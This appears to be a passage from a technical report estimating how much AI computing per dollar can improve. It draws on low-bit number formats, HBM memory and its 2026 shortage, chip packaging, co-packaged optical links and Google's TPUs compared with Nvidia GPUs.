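|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.25 | 1.4× | 37% |
| Ternary | 1.83 | 2.5× | 29% |
| 1-bit | 1.25 | 3.2× | 25% |

A model with 1-bit weights needs 2.3 times as many parameters as one with 4-bit weights, but still takes about a third less memory. These estimates come from models with at most 3.9 billion parameters, and the ternary figure assumes tighter packing than most software uses.

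The memory saving makes models run faster only when memory limits their speed. In a test with one user, multiplying by 1-bit weights was 7.6 times as fast as multiplying by 16-bit weights. At a batch size of 256, low-bit weights gave no speedup, because the chip still did the arithmetic in 16 bits.

Training doesn't take less computation either. Maskey and colleagues kept a full-precision copy of the weights and rounded it at every step, which adds computation. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer missed the advantage of 1-bit weights because they tested nothing below 3 bits. Maskey's result still fits Dettmers's later claim that any further change in formats will trade memory use against speed.

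### Sparsity

Nvidia's sparsity feature skips zeros when two of every four weights are zero. This can double peak speed, but it doesn't halve the memory needed, because the chip also has to store the positions of the two remaining weights. If each position takes 2 bits, four 4-bit weights shrink from 16 bits to 12, a saving of only a quarter.

Removing weights also reduces quality. In one of the earlier scaling laws that Kim and colleagues discuss, removing weights and rounding both reduce the number of effective parameters. Skipping half the weights helps only if the model loses less than half of its effective parameters, and the gain can't exceed the factor of two that Dally already counts. Mixture-of-experts models skip far more weights, but this reduces the number of operations per token without making each operation more efficient.

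### How much gain is left

Many developers already train in 8 bits. Moving to 4 bits makes most of the arithmetic two or three times as fast, but the layers that stay at higher precision hold the total back. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at higher precision, the gain over an all-8-bit run is:

| Chip | With 15% of the arithmetic in 16 bits | With 15% of the arithmetic in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.4× | 1.7× |
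| GB300 | 1.7× | 2.3× |
| Rubin | 0.9× | 1.7× |

Rubin is so much slower at 16-bit precision that doing even 15% of the work at 16 bits would cancel the whole gain. Nvidia's study suggests that 8 bits would be enough for the sensitive layers. Real gains would be somewhat smaller than these, because training also involves communication and other work that doesn't speed up.

In the most optimistic case for training below 4 bits, a chip would run 1-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 4-bit arithmetic. The model would need 2.3 times as many parameters, so the net gain would be 1.7 times. This assumes that rounding activations and gradients to 1 bit does no further harm, which is very unlikely. If rounding the activations and the attention cache did as much damage as rounding the weights, the model would need 12 times as many parameters and training would become more expensive.

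| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 4 bits | none | 1.3–1.6× | 2.3× |
| Below 4 bits | none | none | 1.7× |
| Total gain in training | none | 1.3–1.6× | 4× |
| Growth per year over ten years | none | 1.03–1.05× | 1.15× |

The lowest case applies if Kim and colleagues are right about frontier models. The most likely case is the 1.7-fold gain on Rubin minus a penalty of 10–35% for extra training. Developers who still train in 16 bits can also gain a factor of two or more by moving to 8 bits. For models that already run in 4 bits, 1-bit weights could cut the memory needed for weights by about a third at equal quality, but would add little speed when a chip serves many users at once.

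## Stacked memory, larger packages and optical links

Using numbers with fewer bits speeds up a chip partly because there is less data to move. Memory and the links between chips determine how fast that data arrives, and for some work they matter more than the speed of the arithmetic.

### When a chip waits for memory

A job's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate the fastest a chip can run the job:

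**speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

Speed rises linearly with intensity, the number of operations performed per byte moved from memory, and then levels off. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and its memory supplies 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so its speed levels off at about 300 operations per byte. Below that intensity, the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time because memory can't supply data fast enough.

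A model with 30 billion 16-bit weights fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To write one token for one user, the chip reads all 60 gigabytes, which takes 18 milliseconds. It does two operations with each weight, which takes only 0.06 milliseconds.

Serving several users together helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each user needs a separate key-value cache. If each cache takes one gigabyte, only 20 fit in the remaining memory.

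Training multiplies much larger blocks of numbers. To multiply two matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, the chip performs 1.1 × 10¹² operations but moves only three matrices of 134 megabytes each.

| Job on an H100 | Operations per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a token for one user | 1 | 0.06 ms | 18 ms | 0.3% |
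| Writing a token for each of 20 users | 15 | 1.2 ms | 24 ms | 5% |
| Multiplying matrices in training | 2,700 | 1.1 ms | 0.12 ms | 100% |

Doubling the memory bandwidth would almost double the speed of the first two jobs but would not speed up the third. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that sustained bandwidth, not peak speed, determines how fast a chip can write text. The difference between running and training models has become less clear, though, because developers now also train models by having them write large numbers of practice answers, which depends on memory bandwidth.

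Spreading a model over more chips adds bandwidth and room for more caches, but the chips then have to wait for each other. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on text generation, therefore covers memory capacity and synchronisation delay as well as bandwidth and peak speed.

Computing speed has long grown faster than the bandwidth of memory and of links between chips. Over 20 years, peak speed rose 60,000-fold (1.7x a year), DRAM bandwidth 100-fold (1.3x a year) and bandwidth between chips 30-fold (1.2x a year), according to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024).

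*Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) reports an even wider gap over the last ten years. GPU computing speed rose 2,358-fold, while the bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, rose 22-fold. Madhavan works for Lightmatter, which sells optical links. The computing figure is so high that it almost certainly includes gains from shorter number formats, which also reduce the data to be moved, so the real gap is smaller.

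In the roofline model, Google's TPU v2 needed 77 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach its 16-bit peak, and its TPU v7 needs about 310. Large matrix multiplications still perform well over 310, so training can tolerate the trend for some time. Text generation was already below 77, so it gains very little from the extra arithmetic.

### How stacked memory works

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins DRAM dies, etches thousands of holes through them and fills the holes with metal. It then stacks the dies on a base die, which communicates with the processor. The stack sits millimetres from the processor on an interposer, a layer whose wires are much finer than those on a circuit board.

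Fine wires leave room for many connections, so each one can run at a moderate speed. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins carrying 8 gigabits a second each, which gives

2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes a second

An ordinary server memory module manages about 51. By Ma and Patterson's estimates, HBM4 also moves about ten times as much data per watt as such a module. They list these maximum figures for each generation:

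| Generation | Year | Pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most dies per stack | Largest capacity (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

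Bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or 1.24 times a year. Through HBM3E, the entire increase came from faster pins. HBM4's pins are slower than HBM3E's in this table, and its increase comes from having twice as many.

Nvidia also doubled the number of stacks per GPU, from four on the V100 to eight on Blackwell and Rubin. But the stacks connect along the edges of the processor, which limits how many fit. Adding more requires building a larger package or putting memory on top of the processor.

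### Why taller stacks cost more

A stack's capacity also rose 16-fold, with half of the doublings coming from denser dies and half from taller stacks. Height is risky because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer survives assembly with the same probability, then

**stack yield = (yield per layer)^(number of layers)**

| Yield per layer | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
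|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 92% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

These yields are illustrative, since memory makers keep the real ones secret. Bajarin also describes how memory dies that test well individually have a much lower yield once stacked, even before packaging losses.

This is one reason HBM was getting more expensive before the current shortage. Its price per gigabyte rose by a third between 2023 and 2025. Ma and Patterson report that the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell, reaching 0.54 times its 2022 level per gigabyte by 2025 and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth. They expect HBM and DDR4 prices to keep diverging in the long run. If they are right, HBM will slow improvements in performance per dollar through the 2030s even when supply is plentiful.

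One way around this is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory in the same way as HBM. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, a stack holds 512 gigabytes, while an HBM4 stack with the same read bandwidth holds 48 and uses as little as half the power. Flash wears out when a chip writes to it often, and each read takes microseconds to begin. It could hold the weights of a finished model, which don't change, but not the key-value cache. It also couldn't hold weights during training, because every step changes them.

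### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand from AI data centres has made every kind of memory scarce. The market research firm Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had risen only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

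High prices for ordinary memory also push up the price of HBM, because manufacturers can use their DRAM capacity for either. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the surge in DDR5 prices was giving SK Hynix leverage to charge more for HBM4. By October, Korea Economic Daily expected the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack to rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027, according to *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026). The 2027 price works out to about $36 per gigabyte, well below the $53 that Bernstein forecast in June.

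Rubin has eight such stacks, or 288 gigabytes, so the difference between the forecasts is large:

| HBM price per gigabyte | Memory cost per Rubin processor | Memory cost per rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 (before the rise) | $4,800 | $0.34 million |
| $36 (Korea Economic Daily, for 2027) | $10,400 | $0.75 million |
| $53 (Bernstein, for 2027) | $15,000 | $1.1 million |

Bernstein estimates that more expensive memory raises the price of a Rubin rack by 15%, from $7.9 million to $9.1 million. HBM accounts for about $0.75 million of the increase, and the rack's other memory probably for most of the rest. If performance per dollar improves 1.4 times a year, a 15% higher price cancels about five months of progress. At Korea Economic Daily's HBM price, the rack would cost about $8.8 million.

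Older chips are getting more expensive too. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported an April forecast by SemiAnalysis that B200 prices would rise by up to 20% by the end of the year. A 20% rise on a $35,000 chip is $7,000, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates all of its HBM originally cost. A rise that large would mean either that HBM prices were about to more than triple or that suppliers were adding a margin to the higher cost, unless the forecast was for whole servers, which also contain a lot of ordinary memory.

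Memory's share of spending was growing even before prices jumped. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. It estimates that the four largest chip designers spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. It also reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices.

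SemiAnalysis puts memory at 30% of all spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure is far above HBM's 12% share of the price of a Rubin rack, presumably because it also includes memory and storage in ordinary servers.

The shortage will probably last at least another year. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expects the worst of it to continue until mid-2027, and that supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. Bajarin says customers have already claimed nearly all HBM supply into 2028.

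New factories could then produce a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises this risk. If Rubin racks went back to Bernstein's older price, computing per dollar would rise by 15%. Price-performance would then look better around 2029 without any improvement in the chips, just as the shortage makes it look worse now.

### Larger packages

A lithography machine can print only about 26 by 33 millimetres at once, an area engineers call a reticle. The B200's dies are already close to that size. Companies build larger processors by joining several dies in one package.

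TSMC's main method, called CoWoS, places dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, then mounts the whole assembly on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. TSMC plans to make these packages much larger:

| Production | Size in reticles | Approximate area | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,700 mm² | – |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 mm² | about 10 large compute dies, 20 HBM stacks |
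| 2029 | more than 14 | over 12,000 mm² | 24 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | 40 (a "system on wafer") | 34,000 mm² | – |

The figure of 24 stacks comes from *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). The 40-reticle system would cover about half a wafer.

Dies in separate packages communicate through circuit boards, connectors and cables, and driving a signal that far takes a lot of energy. The wires inside one package are short, so driving a signal through them takes less. A package with ten compute dies would replace five B200s, so it would also save four substrates and some of the boards, connectors and power equipment around them.

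The package would not save any silicon, because it would still need ten dies and each would cost as much as before. It would also have two HBM stacks for each compute die, while the B200 has four. With HBM4, those two stacks would supply about 4,100 gigabytes a second, roughly what each B200 die gets from its four older stacks. If the dies of 2028 do arithmetic much faster than the B200's, they will wait for memory more often unless the stacks improve beyond HBM4.

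Prices for GB200 racks give a rough limit on the savings from larger packages. Patel and Nishball put the rack alone at $3.1 million, or $43,000 per GPU. If each GPU sells for $35,000, that leaves about $8,000 for the central processors, boards, switches, cables and cooling. A larger package can remove only part of this equipment, but if all of it were free, the all-in cost per GPU would fall from $54,000 to $46,000 and price-performance would improve 1.17 times. Nvidia's chip price is somewhere between $30,000 and $40,000, so the limit could be as low as 1.06 or as high as 1.3.

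Higher packaging yields would bring a smaller saving by reducing the number of dies and memory stacks lost in faulty packages. Epoch AI assumed that 65–95% of B200 packages work, and its central estimate of about $1,000 in losses per chip implies a yield of about 79%. But a TSMC vice president said in May that yields for the 5.5-reticle package exceeded 98%, Chang and Chao reported. At that yield, losses would fall to about $80 per chip, saving 14% of the B200's manufacturing cost but less than 3% of its price. The 98% figure may count only failures in TSMC's own assembly steps.

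High yields will matter more as packages grow. At the B200's cost per die and $600 per HBM stack, the 2028 package would contain about $16,500 of silicon and memory, and one failure could destroy all of it.

### Stacking chips and removing heat

TSMC also bonds logic dies on top of each other, which shortens the wires between them from millimetres to micrometres. It plans to offer this for two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as for two N2 dies.

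Heat limits how much arithmetic such a stack can do. A GB200 draws up to 1,200 watts, and its two dies cover about 1,600 mm², so each square millimetre gives off up to 0.75 watts. Stacking one die on the other would double the heat per square millimetre, and the heat from the lower die would have to pass through the upper one or through the package below.

In a simple model, cooling can't remove more heat per square millimetre than it does now, and a chip's power is proportional to its speed times the square of its voltage. Speed is roughly proportional to voltage, so halving the power lowers the speed only to 79% of its original value. Once the voltage reaches its practical minimum of about 0.5 volts, halving the power halves the speed.

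| Logic dies in the stack | Voltage | Speed of each die | Speed of the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 V | 100% | 1.0× |
| 2 | 0.56 V | 79% | 1.6× |
| 3 | 0.50 V | 65% | 2.0× |
| 4 | 0.50 V | 49% | 2.0× |

Three stacked dies give twice the speed of one, so each operation needs about 50% more silicon, and a fourth die adds no more speed. The stack uses half as much energy per operation, but the same slow dies placed side by side would use almost as little and be easier to cool. The model leaves out leakage and temperature differences within the stack, and better cooling would allow faster dies. Even so, stacking logic looks more useful for saving space and shortening wires than for lowering the cost of arithmetic.

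Putting memory on logic makes more sense, at least for running models. Ma and Patterson describe two versions. Designers could put arithmetic circuits in the base die of an HBM stack, which would keep bandwidth the same but use a third to a half of the power, because data travels less far. Or they could design a new, denser connection between memory and logic, which would raise bandwidth as well.

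Both versions are harder to cool than flat chips. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly at low voltage. This would slow text generation only a little, because memory already limits its speed. It would slow large matrix multiplications more, so the approach is much less suited to training.

### Copper and optical links

AI data centres connect their GPUs through two main networks. In a GB300 rack, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second to and from each GPU over copper cables. Between racks, each GPU gets about 100 gigabytes a second over optical fibre. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) explains why copper still dominates inside the rack and why it can't go much further.

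At 200 gigabits a second per wire pair, a copper cable works over two metres at most, so everything on the fast network has to fit in one or two racks. Nvidia's GB200 connected 72 GPUs this way, and its planned Kyber rack will connect 144 GPU packages, which makes power delivery and cooling very difficult.

Copper links are also getting harder to speed up. NVLink's bandwidth rose 11-fold from its first generation to its fifth, almost entirely because each lane became ten times as fast. Nvidia then doubled bandwidth for Rubin by sending signals both ways over the same wires at once. Faster signals fade over shorter distances, so Patel and colleagues doubt that the next doubling will work over useful distances. Optical links can gain bandwidth in other ways, such as by adding fibres or sending several colours of light through each one.

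Most optical links today use pluggable transceivers, modules that slot into the front of a switch. The electrical signal weakens so much over the 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch chip to the transceiver that a special processor has to restore it. That processor uses about half of the transceiver's power.

Co-packaged optics converts electrical signals to light inside the same package as the chip. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres, so the signal no longer needs restoring. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* gives the loss as 22 decibels for a pluggable link and about 4 for a co-packaged one. About 40% of the signal's power therefore gets through a co-packaged link, compared with 0.6% for a pluggable one.

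| Optics for an 800-gigabit link, one end | Power | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Pluggable, estimated by Patel and colleagues | 16–17 W | 20–21 pJ |
| Pluggable, reported by Meta | 15 W | 19 pJ |
| Co-packaged in an Nvidia switch, estimated by Patel and colleagues | 4–5 W | 5–6 pJ |
| Co-packaged in a Broadcom switch, reported by Meta | 5.4 W | 7 pJ |

Copper cables use no power of their own, so Patel and colleagues recommend copper wherever it can reach. Carrying a GB200's NVLink traffic over pluggable optics would take nine 800-gigabit transceivers at each end, or about 300 watts per GPU, a quarter of what the chip draws. Co-packaged optics would need about 80 watts, which could be acceptable for connecting hundreds of GPUs across several racks, but 300 watts almost certainly isn't.

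### Co-packaged optics in 2026

The first products are for the slower network between racks. By July, Nvidia had begun shipping its Spectrum-X optical switch to selected partners and Broadcom was shipping its own in limited numbers, according to TrendForce in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. TrendForce warned that low yields of optical parts and a lack of packaging capacity could limit growth. Nvidia now lists Spectrum-X as being in full production. TSMC is also starting production of a version of its optical engine that sits inside the package in 2026, which it says is twice as power-efficient as a pluggable version and cuts delay by a factor of ten.

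The largest deployment so far belongs to the cloud company Lambda, which in November announced that it had connected more than 10,000 GB300-generation GPUs in Quebec. Its benchmarks, described in Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, compare the new optics with pluggable ones:

| Measure | Result with co-packaged optics |
|---|---|
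| Throughput | the same |
| Delay within a rack | 3.8% lower |
| Delay across a pod, the largest group tested | 10.1% lower |
| Median temperature of the optics | 36°C instead of 51°C |

Equal throughput suggests that the optics alone will do little to speed up training. Lower delay helps text generation more than training, because the chips exchange small messages for every token. But the 10% reduction is much smaller than TSMC's tenfold reduction, probably because the optics cause only a small part of the delay between GPUs.

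The percentage of power saved also shrinks when the measurement covers more than the optics. NVIDIA claims a 3.5-fold improvement in power efficiency for the links. In Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, a whole switch draws 3.95 kilowatts instead of 7.0, a 1.8-fold improvement. In a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, 216 such switches would save 658 kilowatts. Lambda calculates that this could power 470 more GPUs at 1,400 watts each, an increase of 4.5%. But each GPU also needs power for its share of the servers and network, which brings the total to about 2.2 kilowatts by Patel and colleagues' figures, so the gain is closer to 300 GPUs, or 3%.

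Patel and colleagues reach similar results for a GB300 cluster. The network uses only 9% of the cluster's power, so a 23% saving on the network lowers the total by 2%. The saving reaches 4% if switches with more ports allow a simpler network. With *k* ports per switch and *L* layers of switches, a network can connect

**2 × (*k* ÷ 2)^*L***

Two layers of 128-port switches connect 8,192 GPUs, and two layers of 512-port switches connect 131,072, so a very large cluster with the larger switches does not need a third layer.

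Nvidia said in a conference presentation (Shainer, 2025) that optical networks use 10% as much power as computing. That is close to Patel and colleagues' 9% for the entire network, so Nvidia's figure probably includes the switches. The transceivers alone use about 4% of the power in a cluster of 200,000 GB300s.

### Reliability

Large clusters contain so many transceivers that some fail every day. Lambda counts about 655,000 in a data centre with 128,000 GPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta has found that one type of pluggable transceiver runs for an average of about 550,000 hours before failing, while co-packaged links averaged 2.6 million hours in its tests. If those rates applied to all 655,000 connections, pluggable optics would fail about 29 times a day and co-packaged optics about six times.

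Fewer link failures mean fewer interrupted training runs, but evidence of better reliability is still limited. Broadcom (2025) announced a million port-hours at Meta without a dropped link, and Meta later extended the test to 15 million. Each switch counts as 128 ports, so the whole test covered only 15 switches for 11 months in a laboratory. A working data centre could be harder on the equipment because of dust and changing temperatures.

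When a co-packaged link does fail, the damage can also be greater. A technician can replace a bad pluggable transceiver in minutes while the data takes another route. A co-packaged failure could disable several ports or even a whole switch, Meta engineer Drew Alduino said, according to Converge Digest. For this reason, Nvidia keeps the lasers, the parts most likely to fail, in removable modules.

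Pluggable optics are also improving. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) describes a denser, better-cooled type that would let operators keep using replaceable parts.

Patel and colleagues expect co-packaged optics to matter most on the fast network between GPUs, where it could connect many more chips than copper can. Nvidia is staying with copper there into 2027 and 2028, and they think it will switch to optics with its Feynman generation, after Rubin Ultra. Amazon may switch around the same time with Trainium 4. Any large effect on performance would therefore come near the end of the decade.

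### How much cheaper links could save

Nesov's estimate for an H100 campus includes $8,200 per chip for networking and $2,000 for connecting 100,000 chips. If all of that were free, the cost would fall from $49,000 to $38,800, and price-performance would improve by

49,000 ÷ 38,800 ≈ 1.26 times

Most estimates for other systems are lower:

| System | Networking's share of the cost | Gain if it were free |
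|---|---|---|
| H100 campus (Nesov) | 21% | 1.26× |
| GB200 rack (Patel and Nishball), including storage | 21% | 1.26× |
| GB300 cluster (Patel and colleagues) | 15–18% | 1.18–1.22× |
| AI data centre (Bernstein) | 13% | 1.15× |

The last figure comes from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The rows for complete GB200 and GB300 systems exclude the copper network inside the rack, which is part of the rack's price, so the true ceiling for those systems is somewhat higher.

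Co-packaged optics would achieve only a fraction of this. Patel and colleagues estimate that it lowers the total cost of a GB300 cluster by 3%, or by up to 7% with a two-layer network, which improves performance per dollar by a factor of 1.03 to 1.08. The saving is small partly because the switch maker adds its own margin to the optics. The optical engines for one Nvidia switch cost about $36,000 to make, half as much as the equivalent transceivers, but at a 60% gross margin the buyer pays $80,000–90,000.

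Faster links could be worth more than cheaper ones, because they can raise utilisation. If the chips in a training run spend a quarter of their time waiting for the network, removing the wait would make the run 1.33 times as fast. A free and instantaneous network would then multiply useful computing per dollar by 1.26 × 1.33, or about 1.7. Over ten years, that is a factor of 1.05 a year. The part from shorter waits is already included in the gain from raising utilisation from 20% to 40%.

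## Specialised digital chips and supplier profit margins

Designers can make computing cheaper by leaving out circuits that AI models don't use, although every accelerator still needs memory and links. Google has done this with its TPUs for a decade. By one measure, its TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but most of that gap comes from Nvidia's profit margin.

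### What a specialised chip leaves out

An ordinary processor has to run any program, so it needs a lot of circuitry to work out what the program will do next. In an Intel Skylake core, control circuits take up 30% of the area, caches 33% and arithmetic only 21%. In the TPU v2, control takes up 2% and arithmetic 39%.

A language model repeats the same few operations in a predictable order, so software can plan the work in advance. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, explain that TPUs rely on the compiler, rather than caches, to decide when each block of data moves between HBM and the chip's own memory. A single long instruction, 322 bits in the TPU v2, controls many circuits at once. The TPU v2's matrix unit multiplies only 16-bit numbers, so it doesn't need larger multipliers for more precise formats.

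### How a systolic array reuses data

TPUs do most of their arithmetic in systolic arrays, which are grids of simple cells that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. According to *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017), the TPU was the first commercially successful processor based on a systolic array.

Take a 2 × 2 array that multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by four weights. Each cell holds one weight. The 5 enters the top row from the left, and the 6 enters the bottom row one step later. Inputs move right and sums move down:

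| Step | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 | – | – | – |
| 2 | next input | 5 × 1 = 5 | 6 × 3 + 10 = 28 | – |
| 3 | next input | next input | next input | 6 × 4 + 5 = 29 |

The results, 28 and 29, leave at the bottom. New inputs follow one step behind, so all the cells stay busy. The chip reads each input once, uses it in every column, and doesn't need to store the partial sums 10 and 5 in memory.

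Larger arrays reuse data more. A 128 × 128 array takes in 128 numbers per step and does 16,384 multiplications. A 256 × 256 array takes in twice as many numbers but does four times as many multiplications.

The drawback is that many matrices don't fill a large array. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-wide array, which leaves 41% of the array's columns idle on average. It needs three passes through a 128-wide array, but only 22% are idle.

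The first TPU ran models with 30 times the performance per watt of GPUs at the time. Tensor Cores have since given Nvidia's GPUs much of the same advantage.

### From TPU v2 to v7

The table shows the TPUs that Google designed for training, using figures from Jouppi and colleagues. The seventh generation is called Ironwood.

| | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5p | Ironwood (v7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
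| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| HBM capacity (GiB) | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 192 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| On-chip vector memory (MiB) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| Chips in the largest pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Pod speed per watt, relative to v2 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 29.3 |

The last row overstates Ironwood's gain over the TPU v2, because Google counts Ironwood's speed in 8-bit arithmetic and the TPU v2's in 16-bit. At 16 bits for both, the gain is about 15-fold, or a factor of 1.4 per year.

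Ironwood's efficiency compared with Nvidia's chips is uncertain. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts Ironwood's power at roughly 600 watts, which would make it 1.8 times as efficient as a GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic. But Google's data show that from TPU v2 to Ironwood, power per pod rose 123-fold while the number of chips per pod rose 36-fold, so power per chip rose 3.4-fold. If a TPU v2 draws 280 watts, Ironwood draws about 960 and is only 1.15 times as efficient as a GB200.

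Price-performance has improved more slowly than efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $3,400 for a TPU v4, $6,000 for a v5p and $12,000 for an Ironwood. In 16-bit speed per dollar, the v5p was slightly worse than the v4, and Ironwood was 2.5 times better than the v5p. From 2021 to 2025, speed per dollar rose by an average of 24% a year before adjusting for inflation.

TPUs have also continued to work well as model designs have changed. An accelerator takes two to three years to design, make and install, so it could be out of date by the time it is ready to use. In 2016, simple layered networks made up 61% of Google's AI workload. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in December 2017. Transformers made up 21% of the workload 15 months later and 74% by 2026. The same basic chip design handled both kinds of model because both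 mostly multiply matrices. A model that relied on irregular operations instead would suit TPUs much less well.

### Chips that give up more flexibility

Google is specialising further with its eighth generation of TPUs, which has one chip for training and another for running models. Google therefore has to predict how much of each it will need. Number formats are another risk. Ironwood can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly, so developers gain less from switching to 4-bit models on Ironwood than on a Blackwell GPU. Much like TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips can run many kinds of model, but developers have to adapt their software.

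Other designs replace HBM with SRAM on the processor, which is much faster to read but holds far less. Cerebras leaves nearly a whole wafer uncut and uses it as one processor. This keeps connections between its cores short, but the wafer needs spare cores because some will always be defective. Groq's first chip was of ordinary size, held all its data in SRAM, and followed a schedule the compiler fixed in advance.

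Large models need a lot of these chips. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 550 billion weights take up about 309 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each:

| Processor | Memory | Number needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB of HBM | 2 |
| Google Ironwood | 192 GB of HBM | 2 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (one wafer) | 44 GB of SRAM | 8 |
| Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB of SRAM | about 1,350 |

SRAM is also expensive. An 800 mm² die on TSMC's N5 process would hold about 4.8 gigabytes if SRAM cells covered all of it. At the B200's cost per die, that comes to more than $90 per gigabyte, compared with $15 for the B200's HBM. A real chip also needs room for wires and arithmetic circuits, so its SRAM costs even more per gigabyte. Chips that rely on SRAM suit customers who will pay for very fast responses. They can run new model designs, but if models or key-value caches grow, the customer has to buy more chips.

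It is hard to say how cost-effective they are, because Epoch AI leaves both Cerebras and Groq out of its price-performance data.

The most specialised chips have a model's weights built into the circuit. The start-up Taalas did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Such a chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory, and each multiplier can be simpler because one of its inputs never changes. But the chip can't run a different model, and it could contribute to training only by generating text for another model.

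A fixed-weight chip also becomes obsolete sooner, because it can't switch to a better model. If a better model makes the chip obsolete after one year, the chip has to do four times as much work per dollar in that year to match a chip that stays useful for four years.

Any specialised chip has to sell in large numbers to repay its design cost, which Jon Peddie Research puts at about $500 million per generation. That is about $360 per chip when spread over the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had installed by February 2026, but $5,000 per chip when spread over 100,000.

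### Why the TPU v6e looks so cheap

Epoch AI estimates that Google's v6e delivers 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. The v6e is about 7% slower, so its advantage comes entirely from its lower price, $4,100 compared with $26,000. However, the $26,000 is Nvidia's sale price, while the $4,100 is what Google pays Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders it from TSMC.

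Manufacturing costs give a fairer comparison of the engineering. Epoch AI estimates that a v6e costs $1,600–1,900 to make. Raymond James put the H100 at $3,320, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins*. By these figures, the v6e is only about 1.8 times as cost-effective as the H100. The remaining factor of 3.3 comes from markups, since Nvidia sells the H100 for almost eight times its manufacturing cost and Broadcom sells the v6e for a little over twice its cost.

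Even the 1.8 is mostly due to the v6e having less memory. The v6e has two HBM stacks and the H100 has five (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *TPUv7*). Three more 16-gigabyte stacks at $15 per gigabyte would add $720 to the v6e's cost.

| Source of the v6e's advantage | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lower markup | 3.3× |
| Less memory | 1.4× |
| Everything else, including cheaper silicon | 1.25× |
| Total | 5.9× |

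The H100's manufacturing cost is the least certain figure here. SemiAnalysis once put the chip's gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) above 85%, which would imply a cost of up to $4,500 at the 2023 price. With a cost of $4,500, the markup would still be the largest factor, at 2.5, and "everything else" would account for 1.7.

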